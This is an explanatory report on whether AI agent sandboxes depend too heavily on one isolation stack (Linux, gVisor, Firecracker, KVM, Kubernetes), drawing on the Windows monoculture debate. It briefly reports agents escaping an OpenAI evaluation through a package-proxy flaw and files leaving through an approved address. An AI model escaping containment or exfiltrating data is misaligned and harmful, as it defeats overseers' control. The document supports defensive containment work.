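# Monoculture risk in AI containment: when isolation depends on one software stack

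## AI containment and the software it runs on

AI containment uses technical measures to limit what an AI system can reach or change, whatever it tries to do. It became a practical concern with agents, which are AI models that run commands, install software and edit files, often without anyone approving each step. Developers run agents, and the code that agents write, inside sandboxes, which are restricted environments on a larger machine. A sandbox is secure only if the software and hardware beneath it, called its isolation stack, work correctly. Most sandboxes depend on the same few pieces of software: the Linux kernel, a handful of programs that isolate other programs on top of it, and Kubernetes, which starts and connects sandboxes across many machines. People still disagree about whether this concentration makes a catastrophic breach more likely, and whether varied software or extra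 barriers would help.

Containment is a separate job from training a model to behave well. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, points out that a perfectly aligned model can still do damage if the system around it allows a harmful action, and that an attacker who has taken over a model gains nothing if the system blocks that action. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that users of the company's coding agent approved roughly 93% of the permission requests they saw and paid less attention as the requests piled up, which is a reason not to rely on human supervision. Containment is meant to limit the "blast radius", the damage that one failure could do, even when the model misbehaves and nobody is watching.

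### One command and the kernel beneath it

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a failing test, and the agent runs a command that installs a missing package and reruns the tests. The command becomes a process, or running program. A process can do arithmetic on its own, but to open a file, start another program or send data, it must make a request, known as a system call, to the kernel, the core of the operating system. Linux has more than 400 system calls, and the kernel code behind each one may contain a mistake. Kernel code also runs with full control of the machine. MIT's lecture notes *Containers and virtual machines* (2025) explain that Linux has no isolation inside its own kernel, so a flaw in one part can undo every protection the kernel enforces.

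A container is the way to restrict the agent's command that adds the least overhead. A container runtime, such as the widely used runc, starts the command as a process with several kernel features switched on. Namespaces limit which files, processes and network connections the process can refer to, control groups cap its memory and processor time, and seccomp blocks chosen system calls. The host kernel, which everything else on the physical machine also uses, enforces these restrictions. Unlike a virtual machine, a container doesn't run a second operating system with its own kernel, so it starts quickly and uses few resources.

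A container has two obvious points of failure, the runtime and the host kernel. Rashidi cites a 2024 flaw in the runtime runc, since patched, that gave a container access to the host's files, as an example of the weaknesses agent sandboxes inherit from the tools they use. In the kernel, according to the MIT notes, new flaws that let a process seize control are found every year. Containers on the same host share its kernel, so "a kernel bug in one container is a bug in all of ...", as Ghosh (2026) writes in *Tracekit Box*. According to Google Cloud's *GKE Sandbox* documentation, a hostile program could then crash the whole machine, copy other customers' data from its memory or disk, or reach other cloud services.

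Filtering system calls more strictly would help up to a point, but ordinary programs use many of them, and a filter strict enough to add much protection tends to break something. The agent's process can also still reach the host kernel directly through the calls that remain, which is why gVisor's introduction for security researchers describes such a workload as "only one system call away from host compromise".

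### A second kernel in between

Engineers have two established ways to reduce that contact, and both put another kernel between the agent and the host.

A userspace kernel is a program that answers the sandboxed process's system calls itself. The best known is gVisor, an open-source project from Google. Its central component, the Sentry, reimplements the Linux interface from scratch in Go, a programming language that prevents a large class of memory errors. When the agent's installer requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table without calling the host. Some requests, such as reading a file from a real disk, do need the host. For those, the Sentry never passes on the original call but makes its own from a short permitted list. An attacker who defeats the Sentry is therefore still confined to a tightly restricted process. According to the gVisor project, the attacker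 must exploit both the Sentry and the host kernel to get out, "which do not share any code".

A microVM goes further and gives the sandbox its own complete Linux kernel, the guest kernel, inside a stripped-down virtual machine. A hypervisor, with help from the processor, confines the virtual machine to its allotted memory. *Firecracker* (2020), by Agache, Brooker and colleagues, describes the best-known example, which Amazon's engineers built to avoid the usual choice between strong but heavy virtual machines and light but weaker containers. The installer's system calls end in the guest kernel. If the agent compromises that kernel, it controls a small machine that contains little besides its own work. How much it gains depends on which other controls operate outside the guest kernel. In the virtual machine of Anthropic's desktop agent, two of the six main isolation mechanisms do, and they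 would survive the compromise. To reach the host, the agent would then have to escape the virtual machine monitor, the program that supplies the virtual machine's disk and other devices, as *SideKernel* (2026) explains in its microVM design for coding agents.

If the hypervisor or the monitor fails, the host is as exposed as it would be with a container. In Firecracker, both depend on Linux. The hypervisor, KVM, is part of the Linux kernel, and the monitor runs as a process on the host, behind the same namespaces and seccomp filters that confine a container. Anjali, Caraza-Harter and Swift (2020), in *Blending Containers and Virtual Machines*, measured how much of the host kernel each design still uses. They counted the system calls that each may make to the host, out of about 350 at the time, and recorded which of the kernel's 806,318 lines of code ran during simple processor, memory, network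 and file tests.

| How the program runs | System calls allowed to the host kernel | Host-kernel lines executed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary process | no filter | 63,163 |
| Linux container | all but 44 | 90,595 |
| gVisor | 53, or 68 with the host's networking | 91,161 |
| Firecracker microVM | 36 | 77,392 |

Both designs drastically cut the list of permitted requests (first column), yet both run more host-kernel code than a program with no sandbox (second column). It is easy to read too much into the second column. The tests ran harmless workloads on versions from 2020, and kernel code that runs on the Sentry's behalf is much harder to attack than kernel code that a hostile program can call with arguments of its own choosing. Even so, both designs still depend on the host kernel.

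The type of sandbox affects which kernel flaws matter. *AI Code Sandboxes* (2026), a comparison of sandbox products, says roughly that code in a container can reach any host-kernel flaw that an ordinary program can, while code in gVisor can reach few of them. It puts gVisor's list of host calls at 84. With a microVM, it says, a host-kernel flaw leads to an escape only if the monitor has a flaw too. Monitor flaws are rare but do occur. The MIT notes put discoveries of virtual-machine escapes at less than one a year, but Firecracker alone had two serious advisories in 2026. One concerned a memory error that an attacker would need further steps to turn into control of the host, and the other a way to overwrite files on the host. Processor flaws lie beneath all these layers, and gVisor's *Security Model* leaves defence against them to the host.

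### Orchestrator and egress proxy

When a developer runs thousands of agents, an orchestrator, usually Kubernetes, picks a machine for each sandbox, starts the sandbox and connects it to whatever it needs. The orchestrator also enforces its own rules about who may create or alter sandboxes, which sandboxes may exchange traffic, and whose work may share a machine.

The strength of every sandbox depends on the orchestrator. In Agent Sandbox, a Kubernetes project for running agents, a single setting determines whether a sandbox runs under gVisor, as the project's *gVisor Isolation* guide shows. Anyone who controls the orchestrator can change that setting. The gVisor project says that gVisor cannot prevent a flaw in the software above it from starting a container without gVisor.

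Kubernetes' defaults are also permissive. According to its *Multi-tenancy* guide, all pods (the units in which Kubernetes runs containers) can communicate with one another unless an operator forbids it, and the rules that forbid it have no effect without a network plugin that supports them. Operators can give each customer separate machines, but the program that manages each machine and the central service that takes instructions for the whole cluster are still shared. A skilled attacker who escapes from a container could use the permissions found on that machine to move to others, so a failure at this level can expose the cluster rather than a single machine.

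The agent's command still needs to reach the network to fetch its package. A sandbox's permitted outbound traffic must pass through a service called an egress proxy. In Ghosh's design, the microVM has no network card. Each connection goes to a proxy on the host, which looks up the destination itself, refuses internal addresses, and checks the name against a list of approved hosts. Connections to hosts not on the list wait for a person to decide. The agent holds only placeholders for passwords and keys, and the proxy replaces each one with the real value in requests to the one service that needs it.

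If the proxy fails, the agent can reach whatever the proxy can reach, even if the sandbox is intact. The Stack reported that the agents that escaped an OpenAI evaluation in July 2026 left through a flaw in a package proxy, not in the sandbox design. A proxy that works as intended still lets through anything an approved destination allows. After files left through an approved address in one case, Anthropic began to treat approving a site as approving every function the site offers.

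### Monoculture and common-cause failure

A monoculture is a population of systems that run the same software and so share its flaws. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole field of genetically identical plants. In AI containment, the term can apply to ten thousand sandboxes running on the same version of one kernel, but not to a single sandbox.

Common-cause failure is the failure of several components together from one shared cause. It can happen across a population of systems, where monoculture makes it possible, or inside a single system. In Ghosh's sandbox, for example, the microVM, the proxy and the store of real credentials are three separate defences against most failures, but they all run on the same host, which the design assumes to be trustworthy. A flaw that gave an attacker control of the host kernel would defeat all three.

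A shared software stack is a concern because the usual argument for having several defences assumes that they fail separately. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) explains that when AI models write, review and test software, the reviewer catches what the developer overlooked and the tester catches what the reviewer missed, unless they all have the same blind spots. Spare copies have the same problem. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) warns that agents built on one model can all fail on the same input, so that their agreement looks like confirmation. Both papers are about AI models rather than kernels, so their reasoning applies here only to the extent that isolation components share flaws.

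*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) models a fleet of agents that share one foundation model and one set of development tools. If the agents fail independently, a larger fleet makes the average loss per agent more predictable. But a bad update to the shared model reaches every agent at once, so enlarging the fleet does not spread that risk.

### One escape or many at once

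"A single catastrophic breach" can mean two quite different events, and much of the disagreement about monoculture comes from running them together.

In the first case, one dangerous AI system escapes once. gVisor's *Security and Vulnerability Reporting* policy defines an escape as a flaw that allows arbitrary code to run on the host machine. For an AI system, the definition should also include exits that bypass the host, such as a faulty proxy. The harm depends on what the system can do and what it reaches. Whether other organisations run the same software doesn't affect the outcome, though it may affect how well anyone had tested it beforehand.

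In the second, one flaw opens many organisations' sandboxes at the same time. No single sandbox needs to hold anything especially dangerous, because the harm comes from the number of sandboxes opened and the lack of unaffected systems to fall back on. This requires shared software, but it also requires a person or an AI system to exploit the flaw widely before operators install a fix. The danger is greatest with a zero-day, a flaw exploited before the software's maintainers know about it, because no fix exists yet.

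Insurers need a similar separation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) distinguishes single points of failure from correlated losses, in which a common trigger hits otherwise independent deployments, and from systemic losses, which arise as agents interact. One kind of event can turn into another. In the fleet model above, a compromise spreads from one agent to others through shared credentials, and it keeps spreading if each compromised agent leads on average to more than one further compromise. A single escape can therefore become a mass breach even if the sandboxes share no software flaw.

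There are three positions on how to respond to monoculture risk. Some people want different organisations to use different isolation software, so that no single flaw opens every sandbox. Others would concentrate on a few components and harden them, because they think heavy testing and quick repair prevent more breaches than variety does. A third group would surround each AI system with successive, independent barriers that share no flaw, credential or supporting service, whatever software other organisations run.

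## How concentrated the isolation software is

Nobody publishes a census of AI sandboxes, so the evidence comes from vendors' documentation, customer lists, engineering posts and a few conference talks, much of it written to sell a product. It is enough to establish which software large developers use, but it rarely shows how much work runs on each option. Some of it is out of date, so a vendor's claim is worth checking against the vendor's other publications.

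### Who uses gVisor

gVisor's own list of known users names 18 organisations, including Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, the cloud platform Modal and the data company Snowflake. Organisations can add themselves to the list, and they rely on gVisor to very different degrees. Google runs millions of instances daily and sells the same protection to its cloud customers. Anthropic uses gVisor to contain the code that its Claude models run in the claude.ai chat product, and regularly contributes to its source code. Tailscale, which makes private-network software, uses only the networking library.

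Being on the list therefore doesn't mean that a company runs its agents in gVisor. Cloudflare is listed because it builds customers' websites in gVisor containers. LogRocket, a software firm, compared 15 sandbox platforms on its blog in 2026 and described Cloudflare's sandbox product for agents only as a "container", without specifying what isolates it. LogRocket listed only gVisor for Modal, but Modal now advertises "VM and gVisor sandboxing".

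The OpenAI entry needs the most care. It says the company uses gVisor for "some higher-risk tasks", such as code execution. The quoted words come from OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (2024), which describes research clusters that run under Kubernetes on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The post doesn't name the tasks, so the code execution example is gVisor's addition. The post is also more than two years old, and at least one OpenAI engineer has since argued publicly for a different design.

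Tencent, the Chinese technology company, has given the most detailed account of gVisor at scale. It uses gVisor for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and learns from the attempts that a grader scores well. Each attempt by a coding agent needs somewhere to run. *Scaling Agentic-RL Sandboxes to the Millions with gVisor at Tencent* (Tan, Liu and Chen, 2026) reports that gVisor is the default sandbox for this work and that the company runs millions of these sandboxes a day.

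Their reasons are mostly practical. gVisor fits the container tools that Tencent already had, and it spares the engineers from maintaining a guest kernel for every sandbox. It also runs inside an ordinary virtual machine. Google's Kubernetes service offers both gVisor and microVMs, and its documentation says the microVMs can run on virtual machines that support nested virtualisation, meaning one virtual machine inside another. The engineers' claim that microVMs need a physical server to themselves is therefore too strong. Google's figures support Tencent's view of the overhead, however. A microVM there takes one to two seconds to start, against less than 200 milliseconds for gVisor, and each one uses a fixed extra 130 MiB of memory and a quarter of a processor core.

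Google's microVMs also can't use GPUs or TPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, so a customer who wants to sandbox a GPU workload on that service has to use gVisor. A hardware limitation can therefore reduce two options to one without anyone deciding to standardize.

Tencent's tests also suggest why so few alternatives to gVisor exist. A userspace kernel has to imitate Linux closely enough that ordinary software runs as it would on Linux itself. Tan and colleagues ran 74,379 test cases, mostly drawn from real software projects, under both gVisor and runc. At first, 85.18% passed under gVisor and 86.78% under runc. The causes of the gap included an unimplemented system call, missing system files, and a bug that made one terminal program occupy an entire processor core. After repairs, gVisor reached 86.91%, about the same as runc. More than ten of the fixes went into the public version.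 gVisor needed this work even after years in production at Google, which may be part of the reason that none of the companies discussed here documents using any other userspace kernel.

### One company, three kinds of sandbox

Anthropic doesn't use gVisor everywhere. Anthropic describes three products with three isolation designs:

| Product | Where the code runs | What isolates it |
|---|---|---|
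| claude.ai | Anthropic's servers | gVisor |
| Claude Code, a coding agent | The developer's computer | Seatbelt on macOS, bubblewrap on Linux |
| Claude Cowork, an agent for office work | The user's computer | A virtual machine, through Apple's Virtualization framework or Microsoft's HCS |

Seatbelt is built into macOS and restricts what a process may do. Bubblewrap is a small Linux program that uses the same namespaces as containers to give a process a restricted view of the machine. Claude Code uses them to let the agent read files and write inside its workspace, and to block the network by default. Cowork uses a full virtual machine because its typical user can't be expected to judge whether a command is safe.

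The designs vary because Anthropic matched each one to the product's users and to what it had to protect, not because it planned to avoid shared flaws. It also generally prefers long-tested components to its own. The variety still limits how much a single flaw can expose. A flaw in gVisor could expose the servers behind claude.ai without affecting Claude Code's sandbox on a laptop.

Claude Code's isolation software is more like that of Codex, a rival coding agent, than that of claude.ai. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, Codex uses Seatbelt on macOS and bubblewrap with seccomp on Linux. A developer on Linux who switches from Claude Code to Codex because of a bubblewrap flaw would therefore still depend on bubblewrap.

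Windows is an exception because OpenAI found no equivalent tool there and built its own sandbox for Codex. Developers who run Codex through Windows' built-in Linux environment still get the Linux version. Codex's cloud service runs in what OpenAI calls "isolated OpenAI-managed containers". OpenAI doesn't name the runtime in its documentation, so it could be plain runc, gVisor or something else.

### Firecracker, Kata Containers and Hyper-V

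Many developers rent sandboxes from specialist vendors instead of building them. Firecracker is the most common isolation software among these vendors, at least by number of brands. LogRocket lists five of the 15 platforms it covers as running on Firecracker: E2B, Vercel, Fly Sprites, CodeSandbox and AWS Lambda MicroVMs. E2B, Vercel and AWS confirm this in their own documents. E2B gives every session its own Firecracker microVM and says it has started more than a billion sandboxes. Its customers include Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, and Manus, which makes a general-purpose agent. Another customer, Rogo, runs 10,000 to 15,000 sandboxes at once for financial firms. Vercel also gives each sandbox its own microVM and kernel.

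Amazon also sells Firecracker sandboxes itself. *Lambda MicroVMs*, a product page from its cloud division, AWS, describes them as built for code written by users or by AI. The same virtualisation layer handles more than 15 trillion invocations a month of Lambda, Amazon's service for running short programs on demand. That figure covers all Lambda use, so it can't show how many agents run on Firecracker. But AI sandboxes are part of a much larger set of Firecracker workloads, so a serious flaw in Firecracker would matter far beyond AI.

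The number of brands can also overstate the variety of isolation software. Dreadnode, which hosts sandboxes for running and evaluating agents, uses E2B's Firecracker microVMs, according to its *Sandbox isolation and network access*. E2B in turn runs its cloud service on Google Cloud. A company that bought from both Dreadnode and E2B to spread its risk would still depend on a single isolation stack.

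Of the remaining ten platforms in LogRocket's comparison, some use gVisor or other microVMs, and one lets the operator choose. Two, Daytona and AIO Sandbox, run agents in Docker containers unless the user chooses something stronger, so by default there is no second kernel between the agent and the host.

Kata Containers, an open-source project, runs each Kubernetes pod in its own small virtual machine, or microVM, while letting operators keep using container tools. Google's microVM option combines Kata with Cloud Hypervisor, a virtual machine monitor that several organisations develop together. Red Hat's *Why your AI agent needs two sandboxes* (2026) describes tests of a coding agent in Kata microVMs on OpenShift, the company's version of Kubernetes. Northflank, another vendor, offers both Kata and gVisor, and falls back on gVisor for GPU work where nested virtualisation isn't available.

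Engineers disagree about which of these designs is better. Abhishek Bhardwaj, who works on agent infrastructure at OpenAI, recommended microVMs over gVisor in a 2026 conference talk. *From fork() to Fleet* (Bhardwaj, 2026) argues that engineers can often fix a slow sandbox with clever systems work but can't undo a breach. He has watched teams try containers and then gVisor before finding that their agents needed a complete Linux machine. Tencent weighed much the same trade-off and reached the opposite conclusion. As long as large users keep disagreeing, neither design is likely to take over completely.

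Azure is the biggest documented exception to this pattern. Microsoft's *Serverless code interpreter sessions in Azure Container Apps* states that Hyper-V, the company's own hypervisor, isolates each session, and recommends the service for running code generated by language models. *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more* (Chu, 2024) announced that these sessions power Microsoft Copilot, the company's AI assistant.

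### Where the brands meet

On Linux, the microVM vendors rely on the same hypervisor, KVM, which is part of the Linux kernel. Firecracker requires KVM, so anyone who hosts E2B's software themselves needs a Linux machine with KVM. Cloud Hypervisor runs on either KVM or Microsoft's hypervisor. Docker wrote its own virtual machine monitor for its agent sandboxes, separate from Firecracker. That monitor uses Apple's hypervisor on a Mac and Microsoft's on Windows, but it also uses KVM on Linux.

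The monitors also share code. Firecracker began as a copy of crosvm, a monitor that Google wrote in the programming language Rust to run Linux programs on Chromebooks. According to Chromium's *Rust-vmm*, later Rust monitors all used parts of crosvm too. Their developers then set up a joint project, rust-vmm, to maintain common components for Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor and crosvm.

One of those components reads virtio queues, the channels through which a guest passes disk and network requests to the host. A hostile guest controls what goes into these queues, so a mistake in the code that reads them could let it escape. *Building the virtualization stack of the future with rust-vmm* (2019), written by Firecracker's developers, says that the two programs had diverged but still had common code for calling KVM, loading a guest kernel and modelling virtio devices. The overlap may have grown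 or shrunk in the seven years since. According to Chromium's page, crosvm most closely matches rust-vmm in two low-level support libraries. Firecracker and Cloud Hypervisor are different programs, but they were not developed entirely independently.

gVisor has a better claim to independence, since its developers wrote their kernel from scratch, though it too needs a Linux host kernel underneath.

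Kubernetes also provides a common layer above the sandboxes. Its *Agent Sandbox* gives developers one standard interface for requesting a sandbox and lets the operator choose gVisor or Kata Containers behind it. This makes it much easier to replace one isolation technology with another, but it also puts both under the same orchestrator.

The network controls may be concentrated as well. Cisco (2026) says that OpenAI chose Cilium, a program that connects workloads in a Kubernetes cluster and controls their traffic. It also says that every major cloud provider uses Cilium in its managed Kubernetes service, though this may be overstated, since Cisco owns the company behind Cilium. Deductive AI, which builds agents that investigate faults in live systems, reports combining Cilium with gVisor. Cilium works through eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small programs inside the kernel. When a cluster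 uses both Cilium and gVisor, the rules that restrict a sandbox's traffic and the barriers that confine its processes can therefore both depend on one host kernel.

### A count by layer

The table shows how many separately written options have some documented use for AI sandboxes. Virtual machine monitors have their own layer because vendors differ more there than in the hypervisor below. The numbers are minimums, since a company may use software it has never publicly mentioned.

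| Layer | Options in use | What they are | Where use gathers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | At least 2 | Kubernetes; in-house schedulers such as Modal's | Kubernetes, at cloud providers and in OpenAI's research clusters |
| Container runtime, process sandbox or userspace kernel | At least 5 | runc, bubblewrap, Seatbelt, OpenAI's Windows sandbox, gVisor | gVisor is the only userspace kernel |
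| Virtual machine monitor | At least 3 | Firecracker, Cloud Hypervisor, Docker's monitor | Firecracker, among sandbox vendors |
| Hypervisor | 3 | KVM, Microsoft's, Apple's | KVM, on Linux servers |
| Host kernel | 3 | Linux, Windows, macOS | Linux, on servers outside Azure |
| Processor | 3 families | Intel, AMD, Arm-based | No clear pattern |

The processors are more varied than the software running on them might suggest, and their differences affect security. Some processors let two threads run on one core, which can leak data from one thread to the other. Google Cloud's service turns this feature off by default on Intel machines that run gVisor but leaves it on for AMD machines, because the two are not equally vulnerable to one family of these leaks. Arm machines on the service have only one thread per core.

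A layer can occur twice in the same system. On Google's Kubernetes service, the host kernel beneath gVisor runs inside a rented virtual machine. An attacker who got through both gVisor and that kernel would control the virtual machine but would still have to get through Google's hypervisor. "Host kernel" in the table means the first kernel outside the sandbox, which isn't always the last one before the hardware.

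### Is there one stack?

Most AI containment does not depend on a single, complete software stack. Claude.ai, E2B, Microsoft Copilot and Claude Code on a Mac have no complete stack in common, and a flaw in gVisor or Firecracker would weaken isolation in only some of them.

The claim is strongest for the Linux kernel, near the bottom of the stack. Every server-side sandbox described above whose isolation technology is public, apart from Azure's, depends on Linux, either directly or through KVM. Kubernetes is the next strongest case, although some vendors schedule sandboxes with their own software. The claim is weakest for the layer just outside the agent's code, where containers, gVisor and several microVM designs all have large users. It also fails on users' own computers, where Apple's and Microsoft's systems provide much of the isolation.

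Containers, gVisor and microVMs can all run on Linux without being equally exposed to its kernel flaws, because they let hostile code reach different parts of the kernel. A flaw in a rarely used system call might let code escape from containers but not from gVisor or microVMs, while a flaw in KVM would threaten microVMs and might not affect containers. A single kernel flaw could defeat all three only if it were in the fairly small part of Linux that hostile code can reach in every design. A universal escape is therefore less likely than it might seem from the fact that most servers here run Linux.

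Nobody has published the market shares needed to tell whether most AI isolation depends on one software stack. The available figures can't be meaningfully added or compared, because gVisor's is for instances running daily, E2B's is for sandboxes started since it launched, and Amazon's is for invocations of a service that mostly predates agents. Azure's share is also unknown, and it alone could change whether most isolation depends on the same host kernel.

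The laboratories' internal research clusters are even harder to assess, and they matter more because they run the most capable unreleased models. Anthropic's account covers its products but not its training systems. Public statements about such clusters can also mislead. After Bhardwaj's talk, The Stack described microVMs as OpenAI's approach, but OpenAI's technical report on its July 2026 security incident shows that the research sandboxes involved were containers, and that the company began requiring virtual machines for high-risk model code only after the incident. In August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) said that many workloads were still paused until they could move to the stricter environment. Neither document names the hypervisor or the monitor that the new sandboxes use, so outsiders can't tell whether the move made OpenAI more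 or less reliant on the software that other developers run.

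## The case for diversifying the software

The argument for diversifying software is much older than AI agents, and its best-known statement is about Windows. When Geer, Pfleeger and five other security specialists published *CyberInsecurity* in 2003, Microsoft's operating system ran on more than 90% of personal computers. They thought this uniformity endangered society however good the product was, and wrote that "the goal must be to break the monoculture."

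### Shared flaws, connection and lock-in

Identical copies of a program contain identical mistakes, so an attacker who finds a flaw in one copy has found it in all of them. The authors thought Windows had more flaws than its rivals, mainly because it was large and complex, but better code from Microsoft wouldn't have removed the risk of a shared flaw. "If the monoculture was all Linux, it would be just as bad," Dan Geer, the lead author, told internetnews.com in *Geer Says He Knew What Was @Stake*. Another author, Perry Metzger, made the same point about Macs, as Ward (2003) reported in *Microsoft Monopoly Puts Computing at Risk*.

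Shared flaws do far more damage when the machines are connected, because each infected computer can attack others. According to the report, worms such as Nimda and Slammer spread quickly because they "did not have to guess much about the target computers". Backup machines that run the same software protect against random faults, such as a failed disk, but an attack that defeats the first machine will also defeat the spare. Geer later went further in *A Rubicon*, arguing that identical spares add to the risk when the opponent is deliberate, and that "diversity of mechanism is required".

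Geer and colleagues argued that Windows users who learned of the danger couldn't switch to another product, as customers normally can, because Microsoft had tied its applications tightly to its operating system and everyone else's documents were in Microsoft's formats. This lock-in kept the population of computers uniform. Many users also failed to install fixes. The patch for the flaw that Slammer used was six months old when the worm struck.

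The report opposed splitting Microsoft into an operating system company and an applications company, arguing that this would just produce two monopolies. It recommended that Microsoft publish its interfaces and offer Office on other systems, and that no operating system exceed 50% of the machines in government or in any critical industry. The report doesn't derive the 50% figure. Geer, in *monoculture on the back of the envelope*, later cited research that found a sharp turn for the worse at 43%. Both numbers concern networks of ordinary computers, so neither can be directly used as a limit for sandboxes.

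### How people received the report

The publisher was a trade association that had long opposed Microsoft, though the authors said the association hadn't paid them. Microsoft was a client of @stake, the security firm where Geer was chief technology officer. The firm parted ways with him that week. It denied that Microsoft had pressed for his dismissal, according to *@stake Axes CTO Over Security Claims* (Fisher, 2003).

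The dismissal brought the report much more attention. Within weeks, members of Congress questioned the Department of Homeland Security about monoculture, and the department's chief information officer said it would probably use more Linux and Unix. Two years later, Geer wrote that the department had ended up with more than 200,000 desktops, all running Microsoft software. Engineers were more receptive than buyers. Krazit (2004) estimated in *Usenix* that about two-thirds of the audience favoured more diversity both before and after a 2004 debate between Geer and Scott Charney, Microsoft's chief security strategist. Companies mostly stayed with Windows because a second system meant paying for a second set of specialists. Bruce Schneier, one of the report's seven authors, later wrote in *Software Monoculture* that the argument gave this cost too little weight.

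Charney also doubted that a realistic amount of diversity would help much. In CRN's *Security Guru*, he argued that more use of Linux might create a "duoculture", which would hardly deter a sophisticated attacker. He thought real diversity would take thousands of operating systems, and that nobody could make them all work together.

### Varying the copies of one program

Engineers can produce thousands of variants of an operating system without writing each one from scratch. Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley proposed a way to do so in *Building Diverse Computer Systems* (1997), six years before the Windows report. They drew on biology, where differences between individual immune systems help stop an infection from spreading through a population. Computers are deliberately made alike, so an attack developed on one will probably work on thousands. If attackers had to rework the attack for each machine,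 only valuable targets would be worth the effort, and their owners could afford stronger protection.

Forrest and colleagues noticed that much of this uniformity serves no purpose, and their rule was to "avoid unnecessary consistency". A programming language specifies what a program must do but leaves many details open, such as where in memory the program keeps its data. Compilers, which turn source code into runnable programs, usually settle these details the same way every time. If compilers randomized them instead, each copy would do the same job but differ internally.

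Researchers tested software diversification by altering a compiler so that it added 8 to 64 bytes of random padding to the larger blocks of a program's working memory. The padding defeated a known attack on a Linux printing program because the attack depended on exact distances in memory. Two other programs ran at almost the same speed with the padding as without it. The researchers demonstrated the defense against only one attack, and they acknowledged that other memory locations remained predictable.

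The best-known form of randomisation is address space layout randomisation, or ASLR, which moves whole regions of code and data to unpredictable memory addresses. Linux also applies it to its own kernel, as *Oreo* (2024) explains. When Microsoft announced ASLR for Windows Vista in 2006, Geer felt "total vindication", according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006).

Some cloud software still doesn't randomise its memory layout. In *Hardening the OSv Unikernel with Efficient Address Randomization*, Wollman and Hastings (2026) found that OSv, which combines a single application with a minimal operating system, used nearly the same layout in every instance. This made attacks easier to repeat, so they added randomisation.

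A more demanding method runs several variants side by side. *N-Variant Systems*, by Cox, Evans and colleagues, describes a design in which every variant receives the same input and a monitor watches for differences in behaviour. An attacker then needs one input that compromises all the variants at once. The defence doesn't depend on keeping the layouts secret, but the system has to do the same work several times.

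### What randomisation protects against

Randomisation is most useful against attacks that corrupt memory, because the attacker usually needs to know where things are in memory. *SoK* (2014), a survey of automated diversity by Larsen, Homescu and colleagues, points out that a monoculture gives attackers economies of scale. They can develop an attack on their own copy of a program and use it against every system that runs it. If the copies differ, they may have to repeat much of the work for each target.

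Address space layout randomization (ASLR) only makes an attack unlikely to succeed. *LIPPEN* (2026), which proposes a way to encrypt memory addresses, puts ASLR's randomness at 19 to 28 bits, or roughly half a million to 270 million possibilities. An attacker who learns the layout through a separate leak no longer has to guess.

Many flaws don't depend on the layout. If a program correctly carries out a badly designed rule, every randomised copy will do the same. Forrest and colleagues also expected their compiler methods to do little against race conditions, in which two programs interfere with each other through a shared resource such as a file. Of the two flaws described in the serious Firecracker advisories of 2026, randomisation could make the memory error harder to exploit, but it probably wouldn't stop an attacker from using the other to overwrite files on the host.

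Linux already randomises its kernel's layout, so sandboxes that run on Linux can have much of this protection today. But serious kernel flaws still appear every year, so randomisation can't replace the separately written systems that Geer and colleagues wanted.

### Applying the argument to AI sandboxes

None of these works discusses AI sandboxes, so applying their argument to sandboxes is an inference. Geer's general rule comes closest to this case: "If a company should not hold a monopoly, then neither should a technology." No single company controls Linux or its hypervisor, KVM, but their dominance would still be a problem under this rule.

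Operators and suppliers could vary the software at several layers:

| What would vary | Who could vary it | Flaws whose reach would shrink | What could remain shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory layout of each copy | The program's maintainers | Memory errors in that program | Design and configuration mistakes |
| Userspace kernel or microVM | AI developers and sandbox vendors | Flaws in gVisor or Firecracker | Linux, Kubernetes, the egress proxy |
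| Hypervisor and host kernel | Mainly cloud providers | Flaws in KVM or Linux | Kubernetes, processors |
| Orchestrator and egress proxy | AI developers and cloud providers | Flaws in Kubernetes or in one proxy | The isolation software beneath |

Choosing a different userspace kernel or microVM is probably the easiest change. The common interface of Kubernetes' Agent Sandbox is close to what the 2003 report recommended for Microsoft. Varying the hypervisor and host kernel would reduce the greatest concentration, but fewer organisations can do it. Agents could still use their Linux tools by running Linux in a virtual machine confined by Microsoft's hypervisor instead of KVM.

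Lock-in is weaker here than it was with Windows, because gVisor, Firecracker and Kata are all open source and no vendor can stop a customer from leaving. The obstacles to switching are mostly technical, such as the GPU limitation on Google's Kubernetes service.

The main concern in the 2003 paper was ordinary users, who had powerful computers but lacked the skill to protect them. Large AI sandbox fleets have professional operators who can update thousands of machines together, so flaws should stay unpatched for less time. Coding agents on developers' own computers are more like the desktops of 2003, because many different people have to install the updates.

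Diversity would mainly reduce the size of a mass breach. Suppose a million sandboxes were split evenly between gVisor on Linux and Microsoft's Hyper-V. A flaw found only in gVisor could open at most half of them, and the operators of the other half could keep working and help with recovery.

Diversifying the software would do much less about a single dangerous escape. In *Monoculture* (Geer and Aucsmith, 2003), Geer similarly distinguished cascades from attacks on something unique and essential, such as an airport's approach radar. He recommended layered defences and replication for the radar, and reserved platform diversity for cascades. A laboratory's most capable unreleased model is more like the radar. Using more products across the industry might even raise the chance of a dangerous escape somewhere, because any one of them could have the fatal flaw.

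### What the argument depends on

The case for diversity assumes that separately written products have mostly separate flaws and that attackers can't easily collect one flaw for each product. The 2003 report's own evidence casts doubt on the second assumption, because Nimda could spread through any of five vulnerabilities. The report cites Nimda to show how attackers combine flaws within a monoculture, but an attacker could also combine flaws from different systems. Charney made the same point in the 2004 debate, according to an attendee's notes, *Is an Operating System Monoculture a Threat to Security?* (2004). Diversity still makes such an attack more work, but it no longer limits the damage to the systems running one product.

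Some of the apparent safety of less common software may also be temporary. *On market concentration and cybersecurity risk* (Geer, Jardine and Leverett, 2020) describes a model in which malware authors ignore Macs until they make up at least a sixth of the market. Mac users are safer in this model because attacking them doesn't pay, even if their software is no better. If diversification succeeded, each alternative would become popular enough to attack and lose that protection. The paper also accepts that large providers often protect customers better than smaller organisations can protect themselves.

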